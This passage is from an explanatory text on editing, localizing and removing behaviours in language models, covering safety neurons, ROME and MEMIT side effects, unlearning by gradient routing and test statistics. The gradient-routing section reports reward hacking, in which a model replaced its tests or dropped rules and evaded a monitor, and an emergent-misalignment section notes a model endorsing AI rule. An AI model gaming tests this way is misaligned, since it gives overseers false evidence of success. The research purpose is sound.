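Li and Kim tested the idea by freezing such neurons in Llama-2 during training on Alpaca. Freezing the two RSN-Tune selections, which cover 0.4% and 6.3% of the network, reduced harmful answers on HEx-PHI from 18.4% to 13.3% and 12.4% respectively. Freezing their own selection of about 7.5% reduced the rate to 12.1%. On AdvBench, though, the RSN-Tune selections did slightly worse than freezing nothing, with 4.2% and 3.5% harmful answers compared with 2.7%. Freezing equal numbers of random neurons would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right ones.

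Another approach is to repair the model after fine-tuning. Neuron-Level Safety Realignment, as Li and Kim describe it, builds a safer reference model, looks for safety neurons whose behaviour has drifted away from it, and restores only those, so the rest of the network keeps what it learned. This should work well if the drifted neurons caused the loss of safety. But the results of Guo, Chen and colleagues suggest that other neurons start to push the model towards answering, in which case restoring the old safety neurons may not be enough.

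To repair a fine-tuned version of the model, a developer can add NeST's stored update instead of repeating the safety training. If fine-tuning has changed a neuron's reading vector from $k_i$ to $\tilde k_i$, the repaired vector is $\tilde k_i + u_{c(i)}$, where $u_{c(i)}$ is the stored update. This takes almost no computation, but it assumes that the neuron still has much the same function as when NeST learned the update.

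NeuronGuard instead aims to make refusals more durable by spreading safety over more neurons. This protects against damage to a few neurons, but not against a change that affects them all. Suppose the cleaning-products assistant refuses when its neurons supply at least 3 units of push towards refusal. If one neuron supplies 4 units and fine-tuning weakens it by 30%, only 2.8 units remain and the assistant answers. If ten neurons supply 0.4 units each, weakening one of them by 30% leaves 3.88 units and the assistant still refuses, but weakening all ten by 30% leaves 2.8 units and it answers.

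Spreading safety across many neurons also makes local editing harder. A developer can easily adjust refusal that depends on a few neurons, though later training can disrupt it by changing those same neurons. If refusal depends on thousands, a company that wanted its assistant to stop refusing harmless questions about swimming-pool chemicals would probably have to change many of them.

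## Side effects and how they stay hidden

An edit to a few weights can change a lot of behaviour, because most neurons and directions in a network serve several functions. Networks seem to store more features than their states have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then have to overlap, so an edit aimed at one feature also slightly affects many others.

These overlaps add up, as a rough calculation shows. In a state with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, so an edit that responds to one feature responds about 1/64 as strongly to an unrelated feature. But if 100 unrelated features of equal strength are active at once, the combined response is about $\sqrt{100}/64 \approx 0.16$ times the response to the target feature. After 50 edits of the same size in random directions, the unintended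 change on an unrelated prompt is about $\sqrt{50}\times 0.16 \approx 1.1$ times the change one edit makes on its own target.

Real features aren't random, and similar keys for related subjects increase the overlap. ROME is designed to reduce it by avoiding the keys a layer uses most, but even the two-dimensional example of a ROME edit changed the output for an unrelated key.

### Collapse after a single edit

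Some single edits have ruined a whole model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to make one CounterFact edit at a time, starting from the original model each time. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between when it predicts ordinary text. They counted an edit as a collapse if perplexity exceeded 1,000. The table also shows scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense on which guessing scores 25%:

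| Model | Edits that caused collapse | Perplexity before | Perplexity after the worst edit | HellaSwag before (%) | HellaSwag after the worst edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 68 | 179,838 | 40.0 | 25.7 |
| GPT-J | 85 | 50 | 184,391 | 49.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 37 | 7,751 | 57.1 | 26.1 |

The worst edit made GPT-2 XL predict text worse than if it had given the same probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

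Most of the harmful edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a common single word as their subject, placed at the start of the prompt. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traces the problem to a mismatch between two versions of the subject's key. ROME's software averaged the key over prompts with extra text in front of the subject, but in one part of the formula it used the key from the bare prompt. The size of the edit was then

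$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk^u}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^T k^u}$$

where $\bar k$ is the averaged key and $k^u$ is the key from the bare prompt. When the subject is the first token, the two keys are very different and the denominator can be close to zero. In the two-dimensional example the denominator was 2/3. If it had been 0.01, the edit would have been 67 times as large.

Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral put a special token before every text, so the subject never comes first. They kept working after the edits that broke the GPT models, but the same edits broke them too when the researchers removed that token. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) presents a corrected version of the method that uses the same key throughout.

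This kind of collapse was therefore largely a software fault, and it doesn't show that every small edit is dangerous. But ROME had been in use for about two years before researchers explained the collapse, partly because the usual tests hid it. CounterFact has 21,919 edits, so 85 collapses would be less than 0.4% of the total and would barely change an average score.

The locality test, which checks whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same, could also miss a collapse in the model's abilities. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed its answer about who makes the program Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The edited model got a perfect locality score, but its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 54.6% on a test of physical common sense where guessing scores 50%. Another edit scored zero on locality but left that accuracy at 70.8%.

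Like ROME, an earlier method called KN can break a model with one edit. KN looks for the neurons that express a fact and changes their weights. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a single KN edit to less than 1% of the weights in Llama-1-7B reduced the model's scores to nearly zero on all eight tasks tested, from summarization to sentiment analysis.

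### Loss of ability over many edits

Damage can also build up gradually. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, edited models to correct medical questions they had answered wrongly. These are the scores for Llama-3.2-3B after 50 edits in a row, in percent. The ranges cover different kinds of inserted text, from a short answer to a long explanation:

| Test | Before | AlphaEdit | MEMIT | ROME |
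|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 60.7 | 58.1–60.0 | 24.4–26.5 | 24.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 64.6 | 64.1–64.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 33.8 | 31.6–32.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 49.7 | 48.4–49.9 | 48.0–51.5 | 46.3–51.1 |

After editing with ROME or MEMIT, the model scored no better than chance on MMLU and solved no mathematics problems, while AlphaEdit preserved nearly all of its ability. TruthfulQA scores hardly changed with any method, and some of the damaged models scored slightly higher than the original, so a developer who checked only TruthfulQA would have missed the damage.

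AlphaEdit did less damage, but a general test could also miss it. After 100 edits, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU's medical subjects fell by 28.3%. Its MMLU score for science and engineering fell by only 3.1 points, and its score on school mathematics rose from 81.9% to 83.6%. The damage was greatest near the edited topic, which few questions on a general test cover.

In *MedKIT* (2026), Thede, Atri and colleagues tested for such nearby damage by updating a model with the result of a cancer trial, then asking it about a different disease in the same group of cancers. They compared 12 ways of updating knowledge, including editing, further training and retrieval from documents, and reported that avoiding interference with unrelated knowledge remains difficult.

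The number of edits a model can tolerate varies widely. Yang and colleagues made 107 randomly chosen CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B with ROME, and its score on part of MMLU fell only from 36.9% to 36.8%. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that most methods did little harm in the first 20 edits, but ROME's results then got much worse. After 10,000 edits, models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Larger models generally held up better under ROME, and instruction-tuned models declined more slowly than base models.

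Small training updates can do as much damage when developers apply them one after another. In the 107-edit test, fine-tuning one layer with a limit on weight changes reduced Llama-2's HellaSwag score from 57.1% to 29.9%. In the medical study, accuracy on medical questions fell most sharply with LoRA, dropping close to zero after 50 to 100 consecutive updates.

Gu and colleagues proposed a repair called RECT, which keeps only the entries of an edit that change a weight most relative to its original size and sets the rest to zero. RECT reduced the side effects and preserved over 94% of the edits' effectiveness, but *FisherEdit* (2026) later reported that models edited with RECT or AlphaEdit got noticeably worse at programming and difficult science questions. In *ManiEdit* (2026), 100 RECT edits that inserted longer passages reduced Qwen2.5-7B's scores on three language tasks to nearly zero.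 Each task has only two possible answers, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers.

Both papers introduce methods that compete with RECT, so their authors had a reason to choose tests that show its weaknesses. Some edits do pass broad tests. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapted MEMIT to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It ran the same six benchmarks before and after editing and found no observable loss of general ability.

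### The effect of factual edits on safety

Editing facts unrelated to safety can still weaken a model's safety. Li and colleagues report that a few dozen edits to Llama-2-7B worsened its results on TruthfulQA and on ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic statements. With many methods, the scores rose again after 100 edits. They suspect that by then the edits had disrupted the models so much that the scores were no longer meaningful, which would fit the TruthfulQA results in the medical study.

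Neither test measures refusals directly. Suresh and Hariharan measured them with XSTest and found that making many edits with AlphaEdit worsened both refusal behaviour and general ability in models that were capable before editing. A company that updates hundreds of product facts in its cleaning-products assistant should therefore retest the assistant's refusals, even though none of the edits concerned them.

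### How an edit distorts related facts

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies why edits damage other knowledge, using a two-layer transformer trained on facts about 2,048 invented entities. The entities were arranged in three different circular orders, and each fact stated which entity was a given number of places, up to four, from another in one of the circles. The model learned over 93% of the facts for each circle. Its internal states for the entities also formed rings, which apparently helped it work out facts missing from its training data.

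The researchers then used ROME to correct single facts that the model had learned wrongly. On average, each correction lowered the model's accuracy on the other facts by about 22 percentage points.

In a second experiment they inserted false facts, which moved an entity's neighbour by one to four places. To measure the distortion, they compared the distances between all pairs of entities:

$$R=\frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}}-D_{\text{before}}\rVert_F}{\lVert D_{\text{before}}\rVert_F}$$

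Each matrix $D$ lists the distances between the model's states for every pair of entities, and the double bars with an $F$ stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. $R$ is zero if every distance stays the same. The table shows the results for facts that the editing method was supposed to preserve:

| Places moved | Average $R$ | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
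| 2 | 20.8 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 25.3 | 75.5 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 75.4 |

Editing a nearby place did little harm, but moving the edit by two places destroyed most of the model's knowledge. Across the corrective edits, $R$ also correlated closely with the loss of accuracy ($r^2 = 0.905$).

Nishi and colleagues found a milder version in Llama-3-8B, whose internal states for the months form a ring. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. The further the false answer was from the true one, the more the ring deformed and the lower the model scored on general exam questions.

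The researchers say their evidence supports a causal link between distortion and lost accuracy but does not formally prove one. A more distant false answer may also require a larger weight change, which could do other damage. A two-layer model that has learned only three rings has few other places to store information, so editing it probably reduces accuracy much more than a typical edit to a large model does.

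### What tests of behaviour edits leave out

Studies of behaviour edits usually check a few abilities that are easy to score. The pinpoint tuning study tested school mathematics and reasoning, and the Behavior Editing study tested yes-no questions and school mathematics. The DINM study tested trivia and summarization, and its fluency measure showed that the edited model produced repetitive text. Several studies of safety training measure over-refusal, but often with easy prompts. O'Brien and colleagues went beyond most studies by testing how their sycophancy edit affected responses to delusional statements.

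Few studies measure the following side effects, all of which could matter for the cleaning-products assistant:

| Side effect | How it might appear | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | The assistant won't say how to store bleach safely | Harmless questions worded much like the dangerous ones |
| Long conversations | It refuses first-aid questions once a user has mentioned fumes | The same question at the start and end of a chat |
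| Agent tasks | It abandons a stock order because the list includes ammonia | Complete tasks that use tools and take many steps |
| Calibration | It gives wrong storage advice with more confidence than before | A comparison of its stated confidence with its accuracy |
| Honesty | It says it doesn't know which products react, instead of declining to explain | Questions about what it knows and why it refused |

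Agent tasks can turn a small side effect into a large one. If an edit adds a 0.3% chance of a serious mistake at each step, a task with 200 independent steps will contain at least one such mistake about 45% of the time, since $1-0.997^{200}\approx 0.45$. A benchmark of single questions would probably miss a change this small.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning can also have hidden side effects. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. In one case, researchers trained a model only to write insecure code, and it then sometimes endorsed rule by AI and extremist politics.

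In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied how this misbehaviour spreads. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). For each of the 12 combinations, they wrote 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts, with a good and a bad answer to each. They fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with 7 to 14 billion weights on the bad answers from one combination, then tested them on all 12 and on 240 other prompts covering 29 topics.

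A second model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, which excluded gibberish. Misalignment spread easily between topics and less easily between tasks. It spread strongly between advice and tutoring, in both directions, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do.

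Further training on good answers from almost any combination brought the rate on the 240 prompts close to zero, so repairing the models didn't require knowing what had caused the problem.

Askin and colleagues used LoRA for these experiments, so this misbehaviour doesn't require unrestricted changes to every weight. Their results don't show whether training only a few neurons on the same data would cause less of it. Their training data was also deliberately harmful, unlike the refusals and helpful answers a company would use to make an assistant safer. But even harmless data can have hidden effects, as when training on 100 ordinary examples removed most of a Llama model's refusals.

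A fair comparison would use the same examples for the local edit, LoRA and full fine-tuning, and run the same broad tests on all three.

### What a test without failures can rule out

Suppose the company asks its edited assistant 1,000 harmless questions and it answers all of them properly. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

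$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003$$

The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A rate just below that would still mean almost 3,000 failures in a million similar questions. As a rule of thumb, if a test of $n$ prompts finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. To show that fewer than one question in a million fails, the company would need to test about three million questions without a failure.

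Published tests are usually much smaller. Safety Circuit Alignment was tested on 159 HarmBench requests. If none of the attacks succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.9%. The misalignment study used 240 broad prompts with one answer to each, so a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2%.

These limits hold only if the test prompts resemble what users will ask and are independent of one another. A thousand questions made by inserting product names into ten templates provide much less information than a thousand separately written ones. The calculation also doesn't cover people who search for a prompt that works, because they don't choose their prompts at random.

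### Comparing the model before and after an edit

Running the same prompts through the original and the edited model can reveal changes that don't show up in average scores. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly before an edit and 585 afterwards. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the 1.5-point drop could easily be due to chance, since its standard error would be 2.2 points. But suppose they came from the same questions, and 20 answers changed from right to wrong while five changed from wrong to right. If the edit were equally likely to cause either kind of change, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

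Comparing probabilities is even more sensitive. Suppose an edit lowers the chance that the assistant refuses a dangerous request from 99.9% to 97%. If each model is tested once, both will probably refuse, even though the chance of a harmful answer could be 30 times as high as before. If the company has access to the probabilities, it can see the change without waiting for a failure.

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models at three levels. It checks other prompts that should produce the same words as the edited one, then the full set of next-token probabilities on random text, and finally scores on general benchmarks. For the second level it uses

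$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_t p_{\text{before}}(t)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(t)}{p_{\text{after}}(t)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $t$. The formula weights each token by its probability before the edit, so it can understate the importance of a harmful answer that the original model almost never gave. Calculating it with the two models swapped gives such answers more weight.

In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for changes that no existing test question covers. They add a little random noise to the encoding of an edited prompt, run the original and edited models on the result, and calculate the cosine similarity of the models' final states, scaled so that the maximum is 100. In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit succeeded on 99.6% of edits, but the similarity was only 67.7. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were 98.6% and 83.3.

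A low similarity doesn't necessarily mean worse behaviour, because the altered encodings don't correspond to any real text and a state can change without affecting the answer. The similarity is more useful for choosing which prompts to examine. For the cleaning-products assistant, the company could run both models on a large collection of past customer questions, rank the questions by how much the answer probabilities changed, and have people read the answers that changed most. This would find side effects nobody had thought to test for, but only on the kinds of questions customers had already asked.

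## Training models so that a behaviour sits in known weights

A developer can choose a set of weights before training, train the model so that those weights learn a particular behaviour, and delete them later. Localization methods instead search for the weights behind a behaviour after training. Boglioni and colleagues used a similar approach in LACUNA to test unlearning methods, and others have used the idea to remove knowledge from models.

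### Gradient routing

In sparse fine-tuning, the same mask applies to all the training data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, made the mask depend on the example. A developer might let text about viruses update only a few neurons in each layer, while other text updates the whole model. The model still reads every example with its full network. Only the backward calculation, which works out how to change the weights, is different:

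$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_u \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $v$ is a point in the network, and the sum covers every point $u$ that $v$ feeds into directly. The developer sets $\alpha_{vu}$ for each example. A value of 1 gives ordinary training, and 0 stops the learning signal from passing back through that connection.

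To remove a topic with gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to a model before training, route text on the topic to them, and delete them afterwards. They first tried this on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories, treating stories about forests and trees as the unwanted topic. When every forest story had a label, data filtering, which leaves those stories out of training, removed the topic most durably. When some stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. But it made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

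Gradient routing can work with incomplete labels because of an effect called absorption. Once the chosen region has learned useful features from labelled text, it also helps to predict related text without labels. This reduces the errors on that text, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same features. In one test, researchers routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the model's state, and that entry also came to favour "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

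The researchers also tried a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing 20 tokens such as "virus" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text, so at first the damage wasn't specific to virology. They then retrained the model briefly on general text and two virology examples. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on virology text, but only 0.03 above it on general text.

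### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. In their main experiment, from December 2025, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology:

1. Before training, reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology.
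2. For an article labelled as biology, run the whole model and compute all the gradients, then set the gradients to zero for every weight outside the reserved region.
3. For a random 10% of the other articles, switch the region off while the model reads the text, and train the remaining weights.
4. For the rest of the articles, train every weight as usual.
5. After training, set all the weights in the region to zero.

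Step 3 prepares the model for step 5. Without it, the rest of the network could rely on the region for ordinary text, and deleting the region would then damage much more than the model's knowledge of biology.

Step 2 masks the gradients of weights, whereas Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations. For an MLP neuron with reading vector $k_i$, writing vector $v_i$ and activation $a_i=f(x\cdot k_i)$, the gradients are

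$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}=a_i\,\delta, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k_i}=(\delta\cdot v_i)\,f'(x\cdot k_i)\,x$$

where $\delta$ is the gradient at the layer's output. Masking the activation's gradient sets $\delta\cdot v_i$ to zero, which protects $k_i$ but not $v_i$. If $a_i=2$ and $\delta=(0.1,-0.3)$, the writing vector still receives a gradient of $(0.2,-0.6)$, so biology text can leak into a neuron outside the region. The mask also blocks the signal that would have passed through the neuron to earlier layers, which distorts what those layers learn. Selective Gradient Masking lets the whole backward calculation finish and then discards the gradients for both vectors.

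### What removal costs and how long it lasts

Losses are hard to compare directly, so Shilov and colleagues converted each one into the amount of ordinary training that would produce it. A penalty of 99% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 1% of the computation. These are the penalties after removal, in percent:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
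|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |
| Filtering out biology | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 96 | 67 | −15 |

The paper also reports a 6% penalty in general knowledge. The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because they were trained with the same computation on fewer subjects. Selective Gradient Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the broader filter did.

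The researchers tested tolerance of mislabelled data by training a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest one tested was this 64-million-weight model. Spanish is also easy to tell from English, so leakage could be higher for a topic that overlaps more with what the model should keep.

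The removed knowledge was slow to return when the researchers trained the models on biology again. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal states on the unwanted topic, returned to its original biology loss in 50 steps. Selective Gradient Masking and the broader filter each took 350 steps, and the narrower filter took 325. Restoring knowledge removed with the region therefore took about as much training as teaching it to a model that had never learned it. These tests measured only how well small models predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous.

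Developers may also want to keep the full model for trusted users. With the settings above, the full model was already poor at biology before removal, with a penalty of 85%. A looser version reduced the penalty to 30%, but removal was then less effective (88%).

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module to each MLP layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always trains its module, and in about half of the batches it also trains the shared weights. The developer can then switch off any module, so one training run replaces five separate runs on filtered data. Results were close to those of data filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the removed knowledge was harder to recover than after ordinary unlearning.

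### Whether entanglement causes side effects

If biology shares much of its structure in the network with other subjects, removing it should do more damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026) by changing the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same.

The researchers trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on Wikipedia. The first had only ordinary training, and the others used Selective Gradient Masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. With more masking, the models' internal states separated biology articles more clearly from the rest. The researchers left the biology region in place and applied three standard unlearning methods to each model, none of which used information about how the model had been trained.

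For the same increase in biology loss, two of the three methods removed about a quarter as much other knowledge from the most separated models as from the ordinary model. The third removed only 1.3 times as much from the ordinary model as from the most separated ones, and the results for different models overlapped. The side effects of an edit therefore depend on how the network is organized as well as on the editing method.

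Wybitul and colleagues point out that masking may do more to a model than separate biology from other subjects. For example, it also concentrates biology in a few weights. Either effect might make unlearning less damaging.

### Moving knowledge and behaviour after pretraining

A company that buys a finished model can't use methods that start at the beginning of pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reduces this limitation for mixture-of-experts models with a method called REX. REX copies the experts, which are small networks inside the model, that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. Further training on hazardous text then changes only the copies, while training on general text changes the original experts with the copies switched off. The developer then deletes the copies and uses a light version of RMU to remove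 hazardous knowledge that remains.

In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, by 48.4 percentage points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised the WMDP-Bio score from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% for the best competing method. However, Jin and colleagues design this later training to take place with the copies reattached, so that the copies can absorb hazardous knowledge before the developer deletes them again. The protection may be weaker when someone else fine-tunes the public model, which has no copies.

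Routing can also work on a behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic puzzles that it had to answer in code, along with a test of its own answer. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, removing one of the rules, or solving an easier puzzle. An automatic monitor caught only the first of these.

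When the researchers penalized the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to removing the rule in about 26% of its attempts. Their method, GRAFT, gives the model two sets of new neurons. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the "forget" set, and other attempts update both. The model also practises separate programming problems with the forget set switched off. During training, the full model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the forget set reduced all cheating to nearly zero, and the model then solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before training. A version without this routing of updates still cheated in about 22% of attempts.

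The kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't catch never became common, probably because the model was already earning the reward by replacing the test. GRAFT could fail if the forget set learned only the cheating that the monitor can detect while the rest of the model learned another kind. The forget set can also absorb useful skills, which the model then loses when the set is switched off. In tests of a much smaller model on six simpler tasks, performance on two of them fell to almost nothing when training didn't include practice with the forget set switched off.

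The evidence for removing a body of knowledge is better than the evidence for placing a value or a refusal policy in a chosen region. Text about virology is fairly easy to label, and so are some kinds of cheating. A value such as honesty affects almost every answer, so there is no obvious set of examples to route to one region. A refusal policy is easier to label, but the developer wants to keep it, and anyone with access to the weights could easily delete a region that held it. Deleting a chemistry region wouldn't help the company with the cleaning-products assistant, because the assistant needs that knowledge.

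### Splitting finished weights into components

Parameter decomposition starts with a finished model and tries to divide its weights into more meaningful parts than neurons or layers. Braun, Clive-Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each matrix as

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^T+\Delta$$

where each component $u_c v_c^T$ reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output, and $\Delta$ is a small remainder that makes the sum exact. Noël's work on sycophancy also split matrices into rank-one pieces, but those pieces follow from a fixed formula. Here, training finds the components, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

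The aim is to need as few components as possible on any one input. A second network estimates each component's importance for each token. The method then weakens the components rated unimportant in many combinations, including those chosen to do the most damage, and adjusts the components so that the model's predictions stay almost the same. Removing all the components rated unimportant at once would be too easy a test, because two that matter might cancel each other out.

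Braun and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million weights into about 10,000 components, of which the model used an average of 205 for each token. The decomposition is approximate. With only the important components kept, the model predicted about as well as it had after roughly a tenth of its original training, and a longer search for damaging combinations of components broke its predictions completely.

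The researchers then edited one component by hand. It responded to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and they replaced its writing vector with a new one, $u'$, that strongly favours the letter "o":

$$W'=W+(u'-u_c)\,v_c^T$$

The model then tended to complete every emoticon as a surprised face. This is a rank-one edit, as in ROME, but the direction that determines when it takes effect comes from the decomposition.

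To measure off-target effects, the researchers compared the edited model's predictions with the original's, both near emoticons and in other text. They also trained LoRA on the same matrix to make the same change. With only 10 examples, LoRA caused less disturbance than the manual edit near emoticons but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, it caused less in both places. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* acknowledges that fine-tuning still has an advantage. The researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few components devoted entirely to them, so this was a favourable case for manual editing.

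In an exploratory follow-up on the same model, a researcher trained a single number, the strength of one component that responded mainly to German. Training on as few as four German tokens made the model's predictions of German no better than chance, with little harm to English. French and Spanish were almost unaffected, but Italian got worse, apparently because the component wasn't purely German. The four-token figure somewhat understates the data required, since finding the component had already taken much more German text.

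Even simple behaviours can involve many components. Six components were enough for a model to predict "her" after "The princess lost" when researchers switched off all the others. But the prediction failed when they switched certain combinations of the others back on, and a more robust account needed 150 components. If refusal in a large model is spread out in the same way, rewriting one component would probably change only part of the refusal behaviour.
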